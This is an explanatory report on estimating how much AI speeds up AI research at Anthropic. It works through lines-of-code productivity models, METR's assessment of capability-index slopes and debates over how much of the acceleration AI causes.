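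A lab could measure the error in its staff's estimates by giving a new model to randomly chosen teams first. It could ask those teams how much more productive the model had made them, then compare their answers with the difference in output between teams with and without the model.

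## Can speedup be inferred from how much code a lab produces?

Counting code doesn't rely on anyone's memory or require anyone to give up AI. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were producing eight times as much code as before. The following month, METR's Thomas Kwa estimated that this much extra code would make researchers about 2.8 times as productive if it was as good as the old code. If much of it is padding or has little use, the figure could be below 2.

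### The eightfold increase

Anthropic counted the lines of code that each engineer merged into the company's shared codebase per day. The figure stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code instead of just suggesting it. It reached 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code.

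The company describes the comparison period inconsistently. It first compares the present with 2021–2025, and later with 2024. Fortune (2026) gave the baseline as "before 2025", and Kwa uses 2021–2024. The last three are equivalent because output was flat until 2025, but including 2025 would raise the baseline. If output that year averaged 1.5 times the earlier level, eight times the five-year average would be 8.8 times the 2024 level.

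The 8x figure is also a mean. Anthropic divides all merged code by the number of people who contributed any in the past twelve months, so a few people running many agents could account for much of the rise. The figure would fall if sales staff started making small code changes, and rise if occasional contributors stopped.

Anthropic calls the 8x figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. However, the company doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, so they have no direct reason to pad their code. Many of them think Claude's code was somewhat worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

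Programmers have long distrusted this measure. In *Programmer "Productivity"*, the economist Brad DeLong responded to Anthropic's chart with an old, possibly invented story about a joint IBM and Microsoft project. IBM argued that it was contributing more because its teams had written more lines, while Microsoft was prouder of how much code it had reworked.

Merged code also leaves out many of the short programs that researchers write to run a single experiment. In 2025, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote about half of Anthropic's merged code, but probably closer to 90% of all code that was at all useful, including scripts run only once. The code researchers write for experiments may therefore have grown by much more or much less than eight times.

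### From code to research

Kwa set out to estimate the serial labour acceleration of Anthropic's researchers. The simplest version of the model uses the Cobb–Douglas formula and assumes that AI helps only with coding. If coding took a share *s* of researchers' time before AI, and they now produce *M* times as much code, then

serial labour acceleration = *M*^*s*

If researchers spend half their time coding and produce eight times as much code, the result is √8, or 2.83. Half is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable, but the result would be 2 if coding took a third of researchers' time and 4.3 if it took 70%.

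The result depends much less on the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. This is surprising, because in the earlier example of a tool that made coding ten times faster, the gain ranged from 1.82 to 10 depending on the elasticity. Kwa starts from the amount of code people produce, not from how fast they produce it:

| Elasticity of substitution | Implied speedup of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Serial labour acceleration |
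|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

A researcher who used to spend 20 hours of a 40-hour week coding would cut that to about 7 hours if the elasticity were 0.5, because extra code adds little without more of everything else. To produce eight times as much code in those 7 hours, the researcher would need a tool that speeds up coding 23 times. The researcher would gain mainly by having 33 hours for other work instead of 20.

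With an elasticity of 2, code can replace much of the other work, so the researcher spends 33 hours coding. A tool that makes coding 4.8 times faster is then enough to produce eight times the code. The researcher gains a great deal from the extra code but has only 7 hours left for everything else. The two cases happen to give nearly equal results.

To derive the table, Kwa combines the general formula for the value gain, given earlier, with a second equation. If *b* is the speedup of coding, *e* the elasticity and *U* the serial labour acceleration, then

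*M* = *b*^*e* ÷ *U*^(*e* − 1)

When *e* is 2 and coding took half the time, the general formula reduces to *U* = (1 + *b*) ÷ 2, and the second equation becomes 8 = *b*² ÷ *U*. Solving these gives *b* = 4.83 and *U* = 2.91.

This stability is partly luck. The elasticity matters least when code output has grown about 7.4 times (e²), and 8 is close to that. If Anthropic's output had grown 30 times, the same equations would give 3.5 for an elasticity of 0.5 and 8.5 for an elasticity of 2. The method will therefore become less precise if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

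The eightfold increase also seems to rule out very low elasticities. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, even a tool that made coding instant would only let the researcher double the other work, from 20 hours to 40, so the researcher would have no reason to write more than twice as much code. Kwa thinks Anthropic's staff probably spend more than 17% of their time coding, which implies an elasticity above 0.5.

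### Routine code and important code

AI probably speeds up writing some kinds of code more than others. A quick script for plotting results is easy to delegate, while a change to the system that trains the company's next model needs careful checking. Kwa therefore separates low-stakes from high-stakes code in the second model. Kwa assumes that the speedup for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup for low-stakes code, and that more of one kind can't easily replace the other.

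Suppose researchers split their coding time equally between low-stakes and high-stakes code before AI. For them to produce eight times as many lines overall, AI must make low-stakes coding 22.6 times faster and high-stakes coding 2.8 times faster. They then write about 12 times as much low-stakes code but only about four times as much high-stakes code. In the model, this mixture is worth 6.2 times as much as the old code, rather than 8 times, so the serial labour acceleration is √6.2, or 2.49.

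Kwa considers it implausible that low-stakes code took up less than 30% or more than 90% of coding time. Within that range, the result varies from 2.33 (at 90%) to 2.66 (at 30%). This model is more sensitive to its assumptions than the first. At a 30% share, changing the assumption about how easily one kind of code replaces the other changes the result by up to 17% in either direction.

### Wordier code

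All of these results rely on the assumption that a line of code does as much as it used to. AI often uses more lines than a person would to do the same thing. Kwa looked at the ten developers in METR's early-2025 trial who had completed tasks both with and without AI. They added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57), though Kwa calls the central estimate "sketchy".

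If Anthropic's code is also 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase in code is 8 ÷ 1.83, or about 4.4 times. The model with two kinds of code then gives a serial labour acceleration between 1.84 and 2.08, instead of between 2.33 and 2.66. In the simpler model, the result falls to 2 if code is twice as long as before.

The trial used the tools of early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how wordy current models are. Kwa argues from the timing of the increase that wordiness can't explain most of it. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, and from what Kwa has heard, the models that followed were not much wordier. Even if the first 2.5x came entirely from wordier code, the later growth from 2.5 to 8 times the old level would be a 3.2-fold increase in real code, or an acceleration of 1.79 by the simple formula.

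But newer models may well write more verbose code. Slashdot's *Does AI Really Make Coders Faster?* quotes Tariq Shaukat, Sonar's chief executive, as saying in 2025 that code becomes more verbose and complex as models improve. Sonar sells tools for checking code quality, so it benefits when people worry about this. Kwa also concedes that code could become more bloated if researchers work so fast that they no longer have time to read it.

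One reader of Kwa's post guessed that AI uses 25% to 66% more lines for the same function, or up to twice as many after counting unnecessary tests and instruction files for AI agents. The reader expected people to tidy up production code more than research code. A reply suggested testing this by giving an AI samples of human-written and AI-written code and having it delete as many lines as it can without changing what the code does. If it could delete a much larger share of the AI-written code, the difference would show roughly how far to discount the 8x.

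Another way to avoid the problem is to measure code by how long it would have taken a human to produce, as METR did in its study of Claude Code transcripts. Padding shouldn't add much to such an estimate, though a useless program that would have taken a week to write still counts as a week.

### Code of little use

Kwa's colleagues at METR generate many things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, or a reworking of a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check.

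Kwa's models partly allow for this by assuming that each extra piece of code is worth less than the last. The value of such code also has a lower limit. If someone spends an hour on a program that would have taken 25 hours by hand, they presumably think it is worth at least an hour of their ordinary work, or 4% of what 25 hours of ordinary coding would produce.

Greenblatt made a stronger version of this argument in 2025, guessing that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce "lots of very low value code". A reader of Redwood Research later objected that developers at good companies are responsible for the quality of everything they merge, so Anthropic's standards would have to have fallen a long way for the extra merged code to be nearly worthless.

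That is a fair objection to the claim that the code is bad, but well-written code can still do little for research. Another reader thought most of Anthropic's new code was for products such as Claude Code, which bring in customers without directly improving the next model. A programmer who uses AI agents reported writing far more code than before, including many minor changes that wouldn't have been worth the effort without AI. They could test product ideas faster, but still found good ones about as often as before.

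Code output has also grown outside Anthropic. Programmers saved about one billion changes to code on GitHub in 2025. By mid-2026, they were saving 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. Some of that growth comes from new users, but it is hard to believe that the world is getting 14 times as much useful software.

### Do researchers divide their time sensibly?

Kwa's method depends most on the assumption that researchers divide their time to produce the most valuable research. Under this assumption, if they choose to write eight times as much code, the code must be worth the time they spend on it. Without it, we could infer very little about the code's value from the number of lines.

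People also write code because it is fun, convenient or expected of them. Kwa acknowledges that AI may have led researchers to code too much by making it more enjoyable. The developers in METR's first trial kept choosing to use AI while it slowed them down, though many of them were new to the tools, unlike Anthropic's staff. One reader added that even without a formal reward, people may write more code because it is a visible sign of productivity, especially at a company that publishes charts of how much they write.

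The assumption can change the answer a great deal. Take the researcher in the last row of the table, who codes 4.8 times faster and now spends 33 hours a week on it instead of 20. If this is a sensible choice, code must be a good substitute for other work, and the acceleration is 2.91. But suppose the elasticity is 1 and the researcher codes this much because it is enjoyable. Code output is still eight times higher, but other work has fallen to about a third of its old level, so the gain is √(8 × 0.34), or about 1.7. Continuing to code for 20 hours would have given a gain of 2.2.

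Kwa suggests that Anthropic could narrow down the elasticity by measuring how its staff divide their time. This would help, but the same measurements could fit either a high or a low elasticity. As one reply to the post pointed out, someone who trusts researchers' choices will conclude that code substitutes well for other work, while someone who doubts that code substitutes well will conclude that researchers are choosing poorly.

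The assumption is more believable for large misallocations than for small ones. A lab competing with other labs would probably notice if its researchers had nearly stopped thinking about which experiments to run, but it might not notice if they spent an extra five hours a week on programs that were enjoyable to write but of little value, particularly when the technology is changing every few months. Anthropic has found that human code review has become a bottleneck, which suggests the company was producing code faster than it could make use of it.

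### How much weight the estimate can bear

Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, with a central estimate of about 2.5 times. If AI also makes the rest of their work 1.3 times faster, the simple model's result rises from 2.83 to 3.22.

Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who helped run METR's trials of coding tools, finds a doubling plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on a single measure. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy, and that about half of the code left after adjusting for this might have very little value. That would leave around 2.5 times as much real code, which implies a speedup of only about 1.6 (√2.5). Rush also worries more than Kwa about who counts as a contributor. If most of the increase came from staff who don't do research, the average per contributor would overstate how much faster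 research has become.

We can't tell from published data whether Kwa's 2.5 or Rush's 1.6 is closer to the true speedup. Each of Rush's discounts is modest and has some support, and two of them together bring the estimate below 2. A speedup far above 3 would require AI to help substantially outside coding, which lines of code don't measure. Anthropic could learn more from its own records by checking how much of the new code is padding and how much researchers use. Even internal evidence may be inconclusive, since METR found that much of the confidential material it saw at the company had several plausible interpretations.

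Kwa's estimate is compatible with Anthropic's lower figures for overall progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports no sustained doubling in the pace of development that the company could attribute to AI. Research also depends on computing power, so under Greenblatt's formula a 2.83-fold acceleration of labour would make research and development only 1.77 times as fast.

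### Why a 52x speedup is something else

Anthropic also published a much larger number, from a test it runs whenever it releases a model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

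The 52x compares the running times of two programs. A program that took 52 minutes now takes one, but this doesn't mean that a researcher with Claude does 52 minutes of research in one. Dividing 52 by 4 doesn't give the research speedup either. Calculating that requires knowing how long a person would take to reach 52x and how long the same job takes with Claude.

The score depends heavily on how inefficient the starting program was. If the starting code had already been 4 times faster, the same finished program would score 13x. A lab's real training code has probably been tuned far more than that, so it has less room for improvement. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speedup, and considers the comparisons between models, and with a skilled person, more informative than the multiple itself.

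The task is also unusually well suited to AI, because the goal is fixed and the model can measure its own progress within minutes. The results are good evidence that Claude has become much better at this kind of optimisation, which is part of AI research, but researchers still have to decide what to train and whether the results are meaningful.

Anthropic compares working time for one incident, in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally have taken two to three days. Assuming eight-hour days, that is about 8 to 12 times faster. But Anthropic picked this case to illustrate what Claude can do, so it doesn't show how much time Claude saves on a typical problem.

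## Are models improving faster than they used to?

Labs write code to make better models, so analysts also try to measure the speedup from the models themselves. They score successive models on one scale, fit a straight line to the scores from an earlier period, and compare its slope with the slope of a line through more recent scores:

acceleration = later slope ÷ earlier slope

If scores rose by 15 points a year until last October and by 30 a year since, models are improving twice as fast as before. Comparing the two rates captures every way AI might help, from writing code to choosing experiments, and nobody has to give up AI or imagine working without it. But it also captures the effects of new chips, new staff and good luck.

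### Combining many benchmarks into one score

A single benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is rarely useful for more than a few years, because early models fail almost every question on a hard benchmark and recent models pass almost every question on an easy one. Epoch AI therefore publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic calculates its own version, AECI, from internal and public benchmarks, so AECI and ECI scores aren't directly comparable.

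The ECI relies on item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability. A model's chance of answering a question correctly is

σ(*a* × (*θ* − *b*))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability. For example, 0 becomes 50%, 2.2 becomes 90% and −2.2 becomes 10%. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

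Suppose an older model scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 10% on a hard one, and *a* is 1 for both. Its ability is 2.2 above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 2.2 below the hard one's. A newer model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50%, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty, 2.2 above the older model's ability. The formula predicts that the newer model would score about 99% on the easy benchmark, so nobody needs to run that test. A chain of overlaps like this can link models released years apart that have no benchmark in common.

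The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. All other scores are estimates, such as Claude Opus 4.5's score of 149.9, which has an interval from 146.6 to 152.6. The two reference models are 20 points and under 14 months apart. At that pace, an interval six points wide covers about four months of progress, so one model's score is weak evidence of a change in trend.

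### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed outside study of whether a leading lab's progress has accelerated. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and put in as much time as about two and a half full-time people.

METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's fuller list of evidence, which also includes measurements from different stages of training, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts of a future model's results. But as Lorica points out, METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

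METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR to do the study.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". This is plausible, since a detailed account of what sped up one lab would help its rivals. Because of the redactions, outsiders can examine the trend in AECI but not most of the evidence behind METR's judgement.

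METR's central estimate of 1.9 comes from AECI scores, and it means that Anthropic made nearly two years of its earlier progress in the year from October 2025. The other estimates that Bot Mutiny reports show how uncertain this figure is:

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
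| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The last row is a judgement about Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks, based on both AECI and the confidential evidence. Most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment held this view, according to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR also calculated from figures in a private Anthropic report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

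Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. METR is therefore less likely to have read its own expectations into ambiguous evidence.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which could make its recent acceleration look larger than it was. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. In that case, the rivals' scores may be a poor guide to real ability, and including them could hide part of a real acceleration.

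### How one model can change the result

Anthropic had already compared slopes in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. The answer depended heavily on where it ended the earlier line and started the later one:

| Model at the break | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

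The estimate more than doubled when the break moved by less than three months, although the slope before the break hardly changed. With the later break, the line after it covered only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so it depended almost entirely on Mythos Preview's score.

Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of its best models up to Opus 4.6, and the line rises by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line, which put it five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, scored only about 1.0 point above the line, which is less than a month ahead and within the normal error. Anthropic left Opus 4.7 out of its calculation of the acceleration because it counted only models that set a new record, and Mythos Preview already had a higher score.

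One explanation is that Mythos Preview belonged to a larger and more expensive class of model than the Opus series. Moving to a larger class could raise scores once without speeding up later progress, but that single jump can easily make a fitted line steeper.

Suppose a lab's scores rise by 15 points a year and it tests a model every three months. Its third model is larger and gains an extra 6 points, after which progress continues at the old rate. Relative to the first model's score, the five scores over the year are 0, 3.75, 13.5, 17.25 and 21. The best straight line through them rises by about 22 points a year, so it looks as if progress has sped up by a factor of 1.5. After another year at the old rate, a line fitted to all the scores from both years would give a factor of only 1.2.

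The models that followed Mythos Preview are therefore more informative than Mythos Preview itself. Mowshowitz thinks a single jump followed by progress at the old rate could explain the public models alone, but not once Anthropic's internal models are included. Adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

A jump and a steeper slope could also have happened together. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) used Claude to redraw METR's chart with different lines. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted the data quite well. When dprkay assumed that researchers needed ten weeks to benefit from an early copy of Mythos Preview, the slope was 1.69 times the old one.

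When dprkay left out the Mythos models, the recent Opus models improved by 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos line's 27 to 29. At those rates Opus would soon overtake Mythos, so the two rates can't both last. The Opus models may have been catching up because Anthropic could train them on the output of Mythos models, in which case their recent slope is a poor guide to long-term progress.

These refits are rough, and dprkay warns that the error bars are large enough that the whole pattern could be noise. Still, both slopes are near the bottom of METR's confidence interval. The published data fit a real acceleration better than a jump alone, but they don't show whether the acceleration is closer to 1.6 or 2.

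### The earlier acceleration of 2024

Progress had also sped up before AI agents could do much research. Epoch AI found that the highest score to date on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the time people take to complete tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

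Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Developers train them largely with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Companies were also letting models use more computing power on each answer, so the effects of these changes are hard to separate.

To check whether the acceleration was real, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability. It fitted each curve to the earlier data, tested how well the curve predicted the performance of models from the following months, then added another model and repeated the test. On three of the measures, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted better than a single line. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several curves that steepen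 gradually did about as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI couldn't determine an exact rate.

Anthropic's acceleration may have the same cause as an earlier one at OpenAI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, argues that the 2024 acceleration was really OpenAI's. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast and took over the top of the index, while Anthropic's rate of improvement didn't double until late 2025. Nobody credited OpenAI's acceleration to AI coding agents, which weren't good enough in 2024, so nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's could be the same benefit from reasoning training, arriving later.

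This shows at least that a lab's slope can double without AI doing much of the research. But Anthropic released a reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, eight months before METR's break, so the explanation holds only if Anthropic did not greatly expand this kind of training until later in the year. METR guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

The 2024 acceleration may also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers. METR's earlier period begins in March 2024, a month before Epoch AI's date for the change, so for the industry as a whole METR was comparing the past year with a period that was already fast. If the two indexes are roughly comparable, the industry's pace is now about 2.7 times (1.9 × 1.4) its 2022–24 level. An analyst could report the same recent progress as a speedup of 1.4 or 2.7 times, depending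 on the baseline years.

### Are equal steps on the scale really equal?

Comparing slopes makes sense only if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Suppose a lab's best score rises from 130 to 145 in one year and from 145 to 175 in the next, so the slope doubles. If each point above 145 takes only half as much improvement as each point below it, the lab has improved at a constant rate. If each point above 145 takes more improvement than each point below it, the lab's rate of improvement has more than doubled.

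In item response theory, equal gains in ability multiply the odds of answering a given question correctly by the same factor. If *a* is 1, a one-unit gain in ability raises a model's chance of success from 50% to 73%, and a second raises it to 88%. The two gains are equal by definition, but they needn't take the same amount of research or be equally useful.

METR's method for measuring time horizons assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of the time they take people increases. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and recalculated the results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.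 Models improving at a steady rate would seem to speed up as they passed through the easier range.

Fithian's result is about time horizons and doesn't show that AECI has the same fault. AECI scores rose in a fairly straight line before the break, which is mildly reassuring, since a badly uneven scale would probably have bent the line earlier. But dprkay suggests that such indexes may tend to produce straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to what current models can do. If so, the earlier straight line is less reassuring, and the index could also hide a real acceleration.

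Time horizons aren't much of a check on the past year either. As of September 2026, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November update and warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Tasks with clear answers

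Most benchmarks consist of tasks with a clear goal and an answer that a computer can check. Developers can use the same kinds of task for reinforcement learning, because a computer can be programmed to reward correct answers. Models may therefore improve faster on benchmarks than on work where success is a matter of judgement.

Epoch AI makes this point about its own findings. The three measures that showed acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, while the fourth, based on a benchmark called WeirdML, showed none. WeirdML allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their training on such conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

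METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing useful tests is part of AI research, so the models' failure to do it is a serious gap. However, these results only show how good models are now. Measuring how fast they are improving at such work would require running the same tests on older models.

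*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work. It compares the length of tasks that models complete with 80% reliability. Estimates based on ECI scores were 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the figure from Google's.

This gap doesn't by itself cast doubt on the acceleration, because if the time horizon for real work were always a thirty-third of the benchmark estimate, both would double at the same rate. But Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted. That would mean benchmarks overstate how fast models are improving as well as how capable they are, though a few months of data from one company can't establish a trend.

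The mix of tasks in an index can change how much acceleration it shows. Suppose models used to improve at the same rate on checkable tasks and on tasks that need judgement, and now improve twice as fast on checkable tasks but no faster on the others. An index of only checkable tasks would show an acceleration of 2, and one that weighted both kinds equally would show 1.5. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, but headlines that say Anthropic is developing AI twice as fast omit that limit.

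### What the earlier slope leaves in

Even with a perfect index, METR's earlier slope would be a historical baseline, not a human-only one. Suppose AI already made progress between March 2024 and October 2025 1.1 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Progress is now 1.9 times as fast as it was then, so it is 1.9 × 1.1, or 2.09, times as fast as the human-only pace of that time. Suppose also that growth in staff and computing power would by now have raised the human-only pace by a factor of 1.2. Today's speedup multiplier against a human-only baseline is then 2.09 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.74. If the human-only pace had instead fallen by a tenth because the remaining problems were harder, the multiplier would be about 2.3 with the same AECI scores.

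## How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

Anthropic's models could be improving faster because AI helps its researchers, or because the company added chips, hired better people or found a better training method. Estimating how much each cause contributed is called attribution. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because faster researchers give a lab a reason to buy more computing power, and that computing power accounts for some of the acceleration.

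### Accounting for the inputs

Economists use growth accounting to explain why a country's output rose. They measure how much labour and capital increased, calculate how much extra output that should have produced, and credit the rest to better technology. For an AI lab, the inputs are training compute, experiment compute, the number and talent of its staff, data, new methods, and the work done by AI. Only input growth beyond the old trend can explain why progress sped up, because labs were already hiring people and buying chips.

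Suppose a lab's algorithmic progress is twice as fast as before. Its experiment compute is 30% above the old trend and its staff 10% above. With Greenblatt's exponents for labour and compute, the accounts look like this:

| Cause | Effect on pace | Share of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Extra experiment compute | 1.3^0.45 = 1.13 | 17% |
| Extra staff | 1.1^0.55 = 1.05 | 8% |
| Everything else | 1.69 | 75% |

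The three effects multiply to 2. The shares come from their logarithms, so they add up to 100%.

The remainder includes any unmeasured improvements and any error in the exponents, as well as AI's contribution. Crediting all of it to AI would put AI's share of the acceleration at 75%. But if the lab had also improved its training data, and this unmeasured change had made progress 1.2 times as fast, AI's contribution would be 1.69 ÷ 1.2, or 1.41, which is only 49% of the acceleration.

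A measurement of AI's contribution could plausibly overlook the role of data. Epoch AI suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress might come from better data. It also warns that existing estimates of algorithmic progress rely on dubious statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of them could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

### METR's estimate of 80%

METR based its figure on internal evidence and interviews, and has not published a calculation for it. Zinner (2026) notes in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* that METR is much less certain about the cause of the faster trend than about the trend itself.

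If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. However, the 80% applies to the present, while the 1.9 covers the whole year since October 2025. METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. If the acceleration was equally large throughout the year, and AI caused 40% of it in the first half and 80% in the second, AI's share for the year would be 60%.

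METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This had been a serious possibility. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd pointed out that Mythos cost about five times as much, which suggested a model about five times larger. Todd also considered whether the acceleration was a fluke or Anthropic was just catching up with its rivals.

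But Zinner notes that METR's finding about training compute doesn't cover the compute Anthropic spends on experiments and on running AI agents. Denain and Wu point out that companies also use compute to generate synthetic data and to train models they never release.

Some of the interview evidence is public. One Anthropic researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, whereas with Mythos Preview implementation took almost no time. Another credited some promising research directions to colleagues who could "spam 10 ideas" at an internal agent system. But one staff member thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for faster progress. These accounts make it plausible that AI sped up research considerably, but nobody could derive a percentage from them.

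Cotra points out that METR's reasons for crediting most of the acceleration to AI are not public. Bot Mutiny reports that the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An outsider would need the estimates of algorithmic progress even to start working out AI's share of the acceleration. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work.

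### Tadepalli's reply

On 28 November 2026, Tadepalli argued that METR's 80% figure leaves out the extra compute for experiments that a lab has reason to buy once AI makes its researchers faster.

In Greenblatt's formula, the value of one more unit of experiment compute is proportional to

(labour ÷ compute)^0.55

If AI doubles the effective labour, the value of another unit of compute rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. The lab then adds compute until another unit is again worth only what it costs. If the cost per unit stays constant, this happens when compute has also doubled. Algorithmic progress is then 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2 times as fast, with labour accounting for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%.

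Tadepalli then applies this split to METR's figure, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post. The result is that 44% of the whole acceleration (55% of the 80%) comes from AI's direct help, 36% from the extra compute, and the remaining 20% from other causes.

The interviews give this account some support. One researcher told METR that they were no longer held back by code, only by ideas and compute. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, where Zinner reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026 and that available computing power had also grown significantly.

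However, Tadepalli's argument predicts what a sensible lab would have done, and outsiders don't know how much experiment compute Anthropic added. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If spending has been growing fourfold every year, growth at that rate explains none of the acceleration. Doubling overall progress requires algorithmic progress to be about 2.5 times as fast, so Tadepalli's argument implies that experiment compute is now 2.5 times what the old trend would have given. If it used to grow fourfold a year, it must have grown tenfold in the past year. We can't confirm this from the spending total, because it also covers final training runs and serving customers.

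Tadepalli also has to assume that METR's 80% includes the effect of the extra experiment compute. METR may have credited that effect to AI because the compute became so useful only once AI arrived. If METR instead counted it among the other causes, Tadepalli's calculation subtracts it twice.

### Testing the assumptions

Tadepalli says the result doesn't depend on this formula. The table shows a test of this claim for a lab where AI doubles effective labour. Compute also doubles, except in the last two rows. The last column uses Tadepalli's assumption that AI and the extra compute together caused 80% of the acceleration.

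| Assumption | AI's share of the joint gain | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's main case | 55% | 44% |
| Elasticity of substitution 0.5 | 46% | 37% |
| Elasticity of substitution 2 | 59% | 47% |
| Labour exponent 0.3 | 30% | 24% |
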